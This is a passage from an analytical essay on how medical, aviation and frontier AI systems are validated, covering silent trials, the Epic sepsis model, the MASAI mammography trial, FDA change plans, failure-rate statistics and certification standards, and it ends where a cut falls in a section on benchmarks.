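For decisions about individual patients, hospitals can adapt weather forecasting's parallel run as a silent trial, in which they hide the system's output from clinicians and later compare it with what happened.

*A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* points out that the length of the trial depends on how common the outcome is and how far ahead the system predicts. If 1 in 100 patients suffers a complication within 30 days, the hospital needs about 10,000 patients to see 100 complications, and then has to wait another month for the last patients' outcomes. For a system that predicts cancer over five years, a silent trial would take longer than most software versions stay in use.

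*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a silent trial that caught a serious fault. Some infants have swollen kidneys because urine doesn't drain properly. Most cases resolve without surgery, but the children may have ultrasound scans every three to six months for several years, and some have more invasive tests. Researchers at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto trained a model to predict from the early ultrasound images which children would need surgery.

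The training data contained 1,643 kidney examinations from 294 children. The researchers tested the model on a random fifth of the data, and it had an AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks patients, of 0.90. From August to December 2020 they ran it on new patients. One team recorded the predictions while the clinicians, who didn't see them, treated the children as usual.

The AUC fell to 0.50, no better than guessing. The model classified all 523 new examinations as needing surgery, so it caught every true case and raised a false alarm on all the others.

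The main cause of the model's poor performance on the new images was their file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Even after the same cropping and adjustment, the new images differed from those the model had trained on. When the team saved them as JPEGs before passing them to the model, the AUC rose to 0.85. The team had suspected a change in the patients, since the new ones were younger and a different share had trouble in the right kidney, but adding age and kidney side to the model raised the AUC only to 0.51.

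AIFS v1 got worse for a similar reason when it started from ECMWF's new analyses. In both cases, an unchanged model received different input. The random test in Toronto couldn't have revealed the problem, because the test images came from the same collection of files as the training images.

The team found its fix by experimenting on the silent trial's data, so the 0.85 is probably a little optimistic. To check the fix, they retrained the model on all the data so far and ran a second silent trial on 202 new children. The AUC was 0.91 or 0.92, depending on the version, which is good evidence that the fix worked. The evidence for particular groups is thinner. For example, the model caught every case among girls, but that result rests on six examinations.

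The ground truth also has a weakness, because the researchers counted a kidney as obstructed if the child eventually had surgery for it. The model therefore learned to predict what the hospital's surgeons would decide, which is the right target only if they usually decide correctly. A silent trial keeps the model from influencing those decisions, but it can't show whether a child who had surgery would have recovered without it.

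Other silent trials have found smaller declines. *From prediction to practice* describes a model that predicted which patients would miss an appointment for a scan. Its AUC fell from 0.65 in earlier tests to 0.61 over 13 silent months, partly because the mix of appointments had changed. In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, an AI system read 884 clinical notes over three months in 2025 and did somewhat worse than on past records. Even when a decline is too small to stop a project, it gives the hospital more realistic expectations.

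### What silent trials leave out

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* searched three databases for such trials published from 2015 to 2025. Of 891 articles, 75 met its criteria. Nearly all reported technical measures such as the AUC. Far fewer checked the system's output against what was true of the patients in that clinic, and those checks varied widely in thoroughness. The studies also focused less on how clinicians would use the system or how it would fit into their work.

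A strictly silent trial can't test how clinicians react to a prediction, because they never see it. ECMWF, by contrast, sends new output to users during its release-candidate phase so that they can find faults in their own systems. A hospital can still learn something about use during a silent trial. Kwong and colleagues measured how long the software took to give an answer (under a minute), consulted clinicians about its design, and asked families how they felt about AI in their child's care. A later trial would have to test whether doctors followed its advice sensibly.

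CANAIRI, an international project introduced by McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, aims to write guidance for silent trials. Its members want hospitals to use silent trials to set alert thresholds, test how well a system fits with existing work and check whether it treats groups of patients fairly. In February 2026, Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reported that no formal guidelines existed and that CANAIRI was still developing its own. McCradden, who leads the project, wants silent trials to become mandatory. Without agreed rules, hospitals that report successful silent trials may differ widely in how much they checked.

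### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals have sometimes skipped this step. In 2018 Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that warns when a patient may be developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested it on their own patients (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

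A study of a widely used sepsis prediction tool covered 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The tool missed 1,709 of those cases, or 67%, according to *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, a summary by NHLBI, the American health institute that supported the research. It issued alerts in 18% of all stays. Random alerts at that rate would have caught about 18% of the sepsis cases, so the tool did better than chance, but only about one in eight of its alerts was for a patient with sepsis.

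The model's AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.77 to 0.83. Part of the gap came from a disagreement about which patients had sepsis. The Michigan team used criteria from the CDC and Medicare, the public health insurer. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic had made no mistake in its analysis but had relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors. Temperature forecasts can be scored without first settling a dispute like this.

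A warning is also useful only if it gives the doctor new information. The model caught about 180 sepsis patients whom clinicians had not treated promptly with antibiotics, or 7% of all patients with sepsis. Its first version used antibiotic orders as an input, so its estimate could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. Using that input can improve the model's accuracy score without helping the patient.

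Some later accounts misreport the 7% as the share of all sepsis cases the model detected, which was actually 33%. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, make this mistake and also blame a decline in performance over time. The Michigan study is stronger evidence that hospitals adopted the model without checking how well it worked on their patients than that its performance declined.

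Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. Hospitals can fine-tune it on their own records, and it no longer relies on the features that outside researchers had criticised most. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. After each health system switched, the old model kept running in the background, so the researchers could compare both on the same patients.

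| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC across the four health systems | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis, when the model catches 60% of cases | 7 to 14% | 13 to 26% |

The new version did better at every site and every alert threshold. But its alerts may have prompted doctors to order the blood cultures and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis, which would make its warnings look more accurate. Wong and colleagues argue that this effect was small because the recorded rate of sepsis didn't change after the switch and hospitals had already been using the old model's alerts. They would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts and couldn't turn them off.

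A single weather model covers the whole globe, but the sepsis model needed a different alert threshold at each health system. Catching 60% of cases required a threshold of 14 out of 100 at Michigan and 37 at another health system. The model also gives no reliable prediction in a patient's first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases began during that time. The researchers excluded them, so the 60% is about 42% of all the hospital's sepsis cases.

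As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 organisations were still using the first. ECMWF can retire an old model everywhere at once because it runs the model itself. Each Epic customer decides when to switch, and may not have compared the versions on its own patients.

The 2026 study doesn't show whether patients did better. A more accurate model could save nobody if the hospital ignored most of its alerts. Finding out whether the alerts help would take a randomised trial.

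### Why mammography needed a randomised trial

Breast cancer screening shows what a randomised trial can add. In many European programmes two radiologists read every mammogram, and radiologists are in short supply. The MASAI trial in Sweden tested whether an AI system could safely reduce their work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups.

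In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram as usual. In the other group, an AI system first scored each mammogram for risk on a scale from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to examine.

In the AI group, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group, and did 44% fewer readings. The share of women called back unnecessarily was almost the same, at 1.5% and 1.4%. These figures were available soon after the screening, but they didn't show whether finding more cancers was better, because some small cancers grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman. They also didn't show how many cancers each group had missed, because women with a clear mammogram don't have a biopsy.

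The researchers therefore chose interval cancers as the trial's main measure. These are cancers that doctors diagnose between a clear mammogram and the next screening, usually because the woman notices a symptom. Doctors find them whether or not the AI system flagged anything, so counting them partly corrects for selective labels. The researchers have to wait about two years after each mammogram to count them.

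In January 2026 the investigators reported 82 interval cancers in the AI group, or 1.55 per 1,000 women, and 93 in the control group, or 1.76 per 1,000. The AI group's rate was 12% lower, but allowing for chance it could have been from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial aimed to show that the rate with AI-supported reading was at most 20% higher, a limit the researchers had set in advance. The trial narrowly met this goal, but it did not establish that AI-supported reading prevents interval cancers.

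Radiologists in the AI group found about 75 more cancers at screening, but the group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers probably would not have caused symptoms within two years. Some may have been dangerous cancers caught early, and others may have been harmless. Telling them apart would take longer follow-up, and detecting a difference in deaths would take a trial with many more women.

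A silent trial could not have produced this result, because the radiologists would not have seen the scores and would have read the mammograms as usual. This trial tested the system, the radiologists and the division of work between them as a whole. Its findings are most likely to hold in similar screening programmes that use the same system in the same way.

Fosset and colleagues argue that conventional randomised trials are poorly suited to medical AI because they take years and the software changes in the meantime. The MASAI trial took almost five years from its first participant to its main result. The definition of a disease can also change during a trial. In 2016 international guidelines adopted a new definition of sepsis, based on organ damage, and models trained on the old definition have performed inconsistently under the new one.

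They propose instead to keep trials but make them more adaptable, and to monitor a system continuously between trials. They treat whether a model is still accurate, whether patients are still doing well, and whether the model is the reason as three separate questions. A model may stay accurate while doctors stop responding to its alerts. Its accuracy may also fall without harming patients, if doctors learn to ignore its mistakes.

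This is a good argument for monitoring, but the slowness of trials seems a weaker argument against them than Fosset and colleagues suggest. A later version of the mammography system would not need a new five-year trial if it ranked the mammograms stored from the first trial at least as well as the tested version did and radiologists used it in the same way. It would need one if they used it differently, for example if they stopped reading the mammograms it scored low.

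Few medical AI systems have evidence of this kind. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports a study of the 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by December 2025. Only 2.5% had a link to a registered prospective trial, and researchers had evaluated three devices for clinical effectiveness. That is very few, even though some devices don't need a trial because they only sharpen an image or measure an organ, and the study could have missed trials that didn't name the device. Among the trials that do exist, Han, Acosta and colleagues found in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* that 70 of 86 reported a positive main result, though researchers may be less likely to publish disappointing ones.

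### Approving the next version in advance

The FDA authorises a particular version of a device, and a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness normally requires a new application. That rule works better for a hip implant than for a learned system whose developer wants to retrain it every year. The FDA therefore lets developers submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. If the agency accepts the plan, the developer can make the planned changes without applying again.

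In a plan, the developer describes the intended changes, sets out how it will make and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. Suppose a company sells software that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software each year on images from new scanners. The company could release the new version under the plan only if it detected at least 90% of the collapsed lungs in a set of images kept out of training, and did no worse than the current version for any age group. If the company wanted the software to detect pneumonia as well, it would need a new application, because the device would then have a different use.

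Change plans are medicine's closest counterpart to ECMWF's numbered cycles. They are stricter in one respect, because the developer has to say beforehand what result would stop a release. ECMWF had no pass mark for AIFS v2 and judged its less accurate Arctic temperature forecasts acceptable. Clayton, who wanted forecasters to settle the scoring rules in advance, would probably have approved of medicine's requirement.

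The weather practice is stronger in other respects. ECMWF runs the new model live beside the old one for weeks and publishes the scores. A change plan can rely on stored images, and outsiders may never see the results. Reusing the same images every year would also weaken the test, as reusing a test season does for a weather model. New images fix this, but they may come from hospitals where the software already influences care. In the earlier heart-attack example, the hospital recalibrated a useful model on such data, which ended the treatment that the model had prompted. A plan that requires only accuracy on recent outcomes could allow the same mistake.

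### Watching a system in use

A weather service makes the forecasts and collects the outcomes, so it can monitor its models without anyone's permission. In medicine, the developer usually knows how the system works but the hospital holds the patients' records, so neither can easily check the system alone. The FDA has long relied on reports of malfunctions and injuries to find faulty devices. These reports work better for a broken pump than for software that misses one tumour in twenty, because doctors may not find a missed tumour until much later, or may not connect it with the software.

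Fosset and colleagues describe the FDA as expecting developers and hospitals to monitor AI devices locally and continuously, but the agency has been less specific about how. In September 2025 it asked the public how people measure AI devices' performance in practice, what prompts closer review, and how to detect a decline. It is unclear whether the FDA will turn the answers into requirements, so in late 2026 its policy on change plans remains more developed than its policy on the monitoring that should show whether the changes worked.

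The agency doesn't yet have much published experience to build on. For *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) searched the literature up to February 2026 and found only 18 empirical studies of what happens to medical AI after development. Some covered silent runs, simulated monitoring or hospitals' preparations. The few studies of live monitoring came mainly from rich countries and leaned towards radiology.

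*Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, reports that most authors recommend monitoring but seldom specify how often to check, how large a decline should prompt action, or who is responsible for acting. It cites an analysis of frameworks for introducing AI into healthcare, which found that 84% of them covered planning but only 24% covered improving the system once it was in use.

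A hospital could answer these questions before switching a system on. For the sepsis model, it might review a random sample of patients each month, including some who never triggered an alert, and agree that the chief medical officer will suspend the alerts if the model catches fewer than half of the cases. The hospital would also need a working alternative. The health systems that tested Epic's second version could compare it with the first because they kept the old model running, but they couldn't turn off alerts long enough to learn how their doctors would have done without them.

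## How much of this works in aviation?

A weather service judges a new model by its errors, and may accept larger errors in one region in return for smaller ones elsewhere. Aviation authorities start from the consequences of an error. Before they approve the software that moves an aircraft's flaps, for example, the manufacturer has to work out what would happen if it failed. The worse the result, the lower the failure rate the authorities permit.

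Aviation meets most of the conditions that make weather forecasts easy to check, but fatal accidents are too rare to use for scoring a new system before it enters service.

### Five classes of failure

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sort failures into five classes, from "no safety effect" to "catastrophic". A minor failure slightly increases the crew's workload. A major one significantly reduces the safety margin, and a hazardous one may seriously injure or kill a few people on board. A catastrophic failure would probably destroy the aircraft.

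The permitted rate is an average number of failures per flight hour. For large airliners, it is below 10⁻⁵ (one per 100,000 hours) for major failures and below 10⁻⁹ (one per billion hours) for catastrophic ones, according to *AC 25.1309-1*, a reference article on the FAA's guidance. The limit for hazardous failures is 10⁻⁷ (one per 10 million hours). The guidance sets no numerical limit for minor failures, but Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* reports that EASA's rules for new aircraft that take off vertically allow one per 1,000 hours.

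The limit for catastrophic failures is one in a billion flight hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives it from a target of at most one accident caused by aircraft systems in 10 million flight hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 potential failures that could each cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate. According to EASA's definition, as restated by the training company Sassofia (2024), such a failure is not expected during the entire operational life of all aircraft of one type.

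Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered this limit reasonable. They calculated that a function that just met it would have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Since an airliner has many such functions, a looser limit would soon lead to accidents. But they argued that nobody could show that software met the limit.

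### How long a test would take

Suppose a function has a probability *p* of failing in each flight hour, independently of other hours. The chance of *n* hours without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small.

A clean record is evidence against a failure rate if that rate would rarely produce such a record. By the usual 95% standard, "rarely" means at most 5% of the time. The testers therefore need

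e^(−*pn*) = 0.05, so *pn* = ln 20 ≈ 3, and *n* ≈ 3/*p*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 10 hours a day.

| Class of failure | Permitted rate per hour | Hours needed without a failure | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | Less than a day |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | One month |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 8 years |
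| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 820 years |

The fleet would fly about 110 million hours in its whole 30-year life, so it would retire long before it finished the last test. Even if the function never failed in that time, the record would only support a claim that it fails less than about once in 37 million hours.

These are the shortest possible tests. If the function fails once, the testers need about 4.7/*p* hours instead of 3/*p*. A system that only just meets its limit has a 5% chance of completing the 3/*p*-hour test without a failure, while one that fails a tenth as often has a 74% chance. A manufacturer therefore has to build a system much more reliable than the rule requires to have a good chance of proving that it complies.

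The 95% also doesn't mean that the system has a 95% chance of being good enough, because that depends on what the testers had reason to believe beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini worked out what someone with no prior view should expect. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the chance of getting through another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

Software that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing. Testers would need a billion failure-free hours to have an even chance of a billion more. Someone who already trusted the software could reach the same confidence with less testing, but most of that confidence would come from the earlier trust. If testers can run the software for only 1,000 hours and want even odds of a million more, they essentially have to believe from the start that it will run that long without failing.

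The same year, Butler and Finelli of NASA reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour flights, which is ten times stricter than the limit in the table. With one copy on test, the average wait for the first failure would be 1.1 million years. With 10,000 copies it would still be 114 years, and they noted that such systems are usually too expensive to test more than ten copies.

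### Can engineers shorten the test?

Testers could try to save time by fixing bugs as they appear, plotting how fast the failure rate falls, and extrapolating. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experiment in which removing six bugs from a program cut its chance of failing on each input from 98% to less than 0.1%. If the trend continued, removing 23 bugs would make the program reliable enough, but finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, leaving those that cause failures less and less often. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

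Another approach is redundancy, in which three teams write the same program separately and the aircraft follows the majority. If each version makes an error once in a million runs, and the errors are unrelated, at least two of the three will be wrong at once about three times in a trillion runs. At one run a second, that is about one failure in 100 million hours, yet each team only has to show a reliability that can be confirmed by testing.

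The calculation fails if the versions make the same mistakes. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program, run on a million inputs, failed together far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one team's program fail will probably make another's fail too. The errors in NOAA's hybrid weather ensemble are also partly correlated, but the ensemble is useful as long as some of them cancel. An aircraft designer who multiplies failure rates together needs nearly all of the errors to be independent.

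Testing can't easily show how closely the failures of different software versions are related. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so two versions with unrelated failures should fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, engineers who tested the system for 100 years would probably see no joint failure, and might conclude that it was hundreds of times safer than it was. Learned systems seem especially prone to this problem, because networks trained on the same images are likely to make mistakes on the same images.

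A third shortcut is simulation. Butler and Finelli conceded that engineers could test an extremely reliable system if it acted rarely and they could run it much faster than real time. They thought few flight systems qualified, since flight controls take in ten or more inputs a second. But a learned system that detects the runway in a camera image might qualify. If each simulated landing took a tenth of a second, 1,000 computers could simulate 3 billion landings in under four days.

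The engineers would then need 3 billion landings with known answers. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each land four times a day would take about 2,000 years to record them. Artificial images are quicker to make, but a clean result would depend on how well they matched real runways in fog, rain and low sun. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited the argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt was now whether engineers could trust the test equipment and the program that decides whether each answer is right.

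They also denied setting a fixed limit for all software, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available about it. Ashmore (2014) defends measurement more strongly in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*. He argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. The table supports him for the lower classes, where collecting the required month of flights is practical.

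### What a weather-style record could qualify

A record of flights could therefore qualify a function whose failure would be minor or major, such as a learned system that points out the runway to pilots who can also see it and have other instruments. If failure would be hazardous, the manufacturer would need to fly a large fleet for about eight years without changing the software. If failure would be catastrophic, a record of flights could never establish that the system was safe enough, though it could reveal an unsafe one.

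Even the one-month test depends on assumptions that flights can easily violate, such as that the hours are independent. If 200 aircraft fly through the same band of freezing fog on one morning, the system is tested 200 times in the same conditions. Forecasts of a single storm are not independent either.

The test conditions must also match those in service. Suppose a runway-detection system works perfectly except in freezing fog, which occurs in one flight hour in 1,000. A test in June might include no freezing fog. With a representative mix of weather, the 300,000 test hours would include about 300 in freezing fog, and having no failures in those hours would rule out only failure rates above 1% an hour. The system could meet its average limit of 10⁻⁵ failures an hour while failing about once in every 100 hours of freezing fog.

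The record also applies to only one version of the software. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair may introduce a new fault, and that another long run without failures seems to be the only way to be confident it hasn't. A manufacturer that retrains its system every year could repeat a one-month test each time, but not an eight-year one.

Collision avoidance illustrates what a parallel run can measure in aviation. When two aircraft come too close, a system on board tells the pilots to climb or descend. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, cites collision avoidance as an early use of machine learning. Designers based the older system, TCAS, on particular scenarios, whereas the standards for its successor, ACAS X, use weighted risk models developed through machine learning. The roadmap gives no test results for ACAS X.

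Suppose an airline ran a new system of this kind in shadow mode, with the new system calculating advice on every flight while the pilots saw only the old system's advice. If each aircraft needed such advice once every 1,000 hours, the fleet would record about 3,650 encounters a year. The airline would soon know whether the new system alerted more often or later than the old one. A year without a missed alert would be evidence that the new system misses at most about one in 1,200 encounters.

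The airline could not count the collisions that the new system would have prevented, because the pilots had already responded to the old system's advice and the recorded flight paths include the effects. Engineers would have to simulate how the aircraft would have moved if the pilots had received the new advice, and the result would depend on the reaction time they assumed. Silent trials in hospitals have the same limitation. A runway-detection system is easier to score because engineers can compare its answer with the surveyed position of the runway, which doesn't depend on anyone's reaction.

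### Judging how the software was built

Nobody can measure the rarest failures, so aviation authorities rely on how developers produce the software. The Air Current describes this approach, called development assurance, as a set of processes meant to give confidence that a system does its job and has no unacceptable unintended behaviour. The main standard is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA issued in 2011. It has five levels of rigour, from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, down to E, for functions whose failure would not affect safety.

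Developers start with what the aircraft needs, derive requirements for each system, and refine those until a programmer can write code from them. A reviewer can trace a rule such as "announce the height when the aircraft descends through 50 feet" down to the lines of code that carry it out and the tests that check them. The reviewer can also trace code back up to the requirements, and any code that serves no requirement needs an explanation. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the decision's outcome.

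No step in this process measures how often the software fails. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that the 10⁻⁹ limit excluded software faults. In 2011 they recalled having said that, under the previous version of the standard, the authorities required a very low failure rate, accepted that nobody could prove it, and then certified the software by some other, inadequate method. Some people had called that summary a caricature.

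A good development process is usually only modest evidence that a product is reliable. Suppose a company has used a method for 20 products and all of them were reliable enough. With no other information, Littlewood and Strigini's formula, (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), gives the next product a 95% chance of success. A passenger would not accept a 5% chance that the flight controls were not reliable enough. The calculation is also optimistic, because it assumes that the next product resembles the others and that all 20 are known to have succeeded.

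The best argument for the process is aviation's safety record. The FAA credits that record to clear responsibilities, disciplined engineering, thorough testing, and the management of risks in service. This is plausible, but the record doesn't show how much DO-178C itself contributes. Others argue that since no one can demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹, the authorities were right to certify software without that evidence. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the industry has collected hardly any of the data that would show which practices work. For example, nobody records how often a property that engineers have "proved" about a program turns out to be false. Weather services are far ahead here because they can use archived forecasts to check whether a model that passed its tests went on to perform well.

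### Why learned components don't fit

No programmer writes the rules that connect a learned component's requirement to its output, and the FAA's roadmap says that this breaks the links on which conventional assurance depends. The requirement may be "find the runway from 3 km away in light rain", but a network of thousands of numerical weights or more carries it out. A reviewer can't point to the weight that handles the rain or say which requirement a given weight serves, and the most detailed description of the system's behaviour is the network itself.

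Code coverage tests also lose much of their value. A network's program mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions, so a handful of images may run every line. Passing these tests would show that the arithmetic works, but not that the network recognises a runway under snow. Engineers also usually list the ways each part can fail and trace the effects, but the roadmap warns that they may be unable to identify a learned system's abnormal behaviour in advance.

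The FAA proposes to separate the network, as a mathematical function, from the software and hardware that compute it. Developers can apply conventional methods to the software and hardware, because an engineer can still check that a computer multiplies correctly. Much of the evidence for the function itself has to come from testing its outputs on data, which brings certification closer to the weather services' practice. Without a traceable design, authorities have to rely more on tests, and the main weakness of this approach in aviation is that feasible tests can only demonstrate failure probabilities down to about 10⁻⁵.

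### What the regulators propose

The FAA therefore wants to begin with learned functions whose failure would be minor. Its staff agree on criteria with each applicant in documents called issue papers, and plan to turn this experience into general policy. The roadmap scheduled position papers for early 2026 on particular uses and gave no date for formal guidance. It is unclear whether the position papers appeared on time. In 2024 the agency thought internationally agreed methods for the most critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a research report from June 2026, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

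The FAA also distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that keep learning in flight. Manufacturers may retrain the first kind on flight data, but each new version needs its own assurance. The agency gives the second kind lower priority because nobody might have tested the version in the air.

Another proposal is to have a simpler, conventional system monitor the learned one and take over if its output leaves a safe range. ECMWF can similarly fall back on its physics-based model, but a forecaster has hours to choose between models, while a landing aircraft has seconds. The roadmap asks why a backup that can guarantee safety shouldn't be used all the time. A sensible answer is that the backup may be safe but crude. For example, it could tell the pilots to abandon the landing whenever the two systems disagreed, which would be acceptable once a month but not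 on every flight.

EASA has written more detailed guidance, which classifies AI systems by their relation to the people who use them. Level 1 systems assist people, level 2 systems make decisions or act under human oversight, and level 3 systems may operate with little or no human intervention in real time. EASA published guidance covering levels 1 and 2 in March 2024. On 10 November 2025 it formally proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act, and on 3 June 2026 it proposed a third issue of the guidance.

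The specifications were still a proposal in September 2026, when EASA (2026) described them to Asian and Pacific regulators. Unmanned Airspace had reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would add the framework to the rules for individual areas of aviation, but EASA's September paper doesn't mention a second proposal.

EASA wants developers to declare the conditions in which a system is meant to work and to show that it performs safely within them. This is a reasonable response to unrepresentative tests, because a manufacturer whose test flights included no snow can exclude landings on snow-covered runways. The declaration helps only if the crew or another system can tell when the aircraft has left the declared conditions. This can be hard, as it would have been for users of AIFS v1 when ECMWF's analyses changed.

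In its paper, EASA also says that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and asks whether the human role is realistic in abnormal situations. Under its approach, a tool may need no qualification if people or other systems fully and independently check its output. This resembles the weather services' distinction between guidance and the official forecast but is stricter, because a forecaster who glances at a model's output hasn't independently verified it.

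The joint standard for learned systems has taken longer than its committee hoped. SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, set up the committee in 2019. The standard, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe, will describe how to develop and assure aircraft systems that contain machine learning. EUROCAE at one point aimed to publish it by the end of 2025, and opened a draft for comment that August (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). Slides from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) that month gave a target of June 2026. EUROCAE later listed the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026.

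Until the standard appears, applicants have to agree with the authorities on what evidence is needed for each project. The delay frustrates manufacturers, but they can still use conventional software for nearly everything an aircraft has to do. Agreeing on a standard too early could do more harm than the delay, since many manufacturers would then build to it.

### Near misses instead of accidents

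Authorities and airlines already learn from events that almost became accidents. Pilots and air traffic controllers file confidential reports of mistakes and close calls. Airlines also search flight recordings for warning signs, such as an approach that was too fast or a landing too far down the runway. The FAA says finding and dealing with these precursors to accidents has greatly improved safety, and its first priority for using AI in safety work is to help find them.

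Suppose the fleet of 1,000 aircraft has one near miss in every 10,000 flight hours, and one near miss in 1,000 becomes an accident. The airline would see about 365 near misses a year but only one accident every two or three years. If a new system halved the near misses, the airline would know within a year, but it would need decades to detect the same change in accidents.

Estimating accidents from near misses works as long as near misses turn into accidents at the same rate as before. A learned system might prevent most ordinary mistakes but fail badly when it meets something unfamiliar. If it halved the near misses to about 180 a year but one in 100 of them now ended in an accident, the fleet would have nearly two accidents a year, five times as many as before, even though its near-miss count was the lowest ever. Similarly, a weather model can have a good average score despite a few terrible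 forecasts.

The number of pilots' reports can rise because pilots have become more willing to file them, as storm reports in Missouri rose when a forecast office began telephoning the police. Flight recordings cover every flight whether or not anyone noticed a problem, so they are better for measuring rates. But analysts mainly find the warning signs they search for, and a learned system may produce one that nobody has defined. Pilots' reports are more likely to describe something new and to explain what the crew thought was happening.

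Near misses can also help engineers estimate the rate of a rare accident in pieces. Suppose a learned system picks the wrong runway in one landing in 10,000, a separate monitor misses one in 1,000 of those errors, and the pilots overlook one in 100 of the errors the monitor misses. If the three failures are unrelated, the aircraft lands on the wrong runway once in a billion landings. Each piece looks testable under the rule of three, with 30,000 landings for the system, 3,000 of its errors for the monitor and 300 errors missed by the monitor for the pilots.

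The monitor is the difficult part, because the fleet would need about 20 years to produce 3,000 genuine errors. Engineers can insert artificial errors instead, but these may be easier to catch than real ones. Pilots in a simulator expect something to go wrong, so they are probably more alert than at the end of a long flight. Low sun could also mislead the camera and dazzle the pilots on the same approach, and multiplying the three figures would then make the landing look much safer than it is.

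A warning also helps only if someone acts on it in time. On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor caused flight-control software on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. The crew regained control and landed safely. The next morning, the software did the same thing on the same aircraft with a different crew, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

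## How much of this works for frontier AI models?

A flight-control function has one purpose, so engineers can list the ways it might fail. People use the same frontier AI model for tasks as different as writing software and planning a diet, and a few ask it for help with crimes. A developer that wants to forecast how a model will behave after release therefore has to decide what to count. The obvious candidates are how often the model gets a task wrong, does harm, or acts outside its instructions. The last matters more now that developers sell models as agents, which take actions such as editing files or opening websites over many steps.

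Some of what frontier AI models do can be checked as promptly as a forecast of tomorrow's temperature. If a model writes a program, a computer can run tests on it within seconds. If a model gives a 70% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates by 31 March, anyone can calculate the forecast's Brier score in April. The evaluator only has to make sure that the model answered before the bank decided, so that the decision couldn't have been in the model's training data.

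Other work has almost no ground truth. If someone takes a model's advice to leave a job, nobody will learn how staying would have turned out. People who use a model to plan a fraud hide what they did with the answer. An agent might do something disastrous once in 10 million uses, which is too rare to show up in most tests. A developer could therefore measure a model's coding ability fairly precisely without knowing much about how dangerous it is.

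### Benchmarks wear out

Developers usually test frontier AI models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers. Weather forecasts can be checked against new weather every day, but someone has to write each benchmark problem, and once the problems are public they may end up in the next model's training data.

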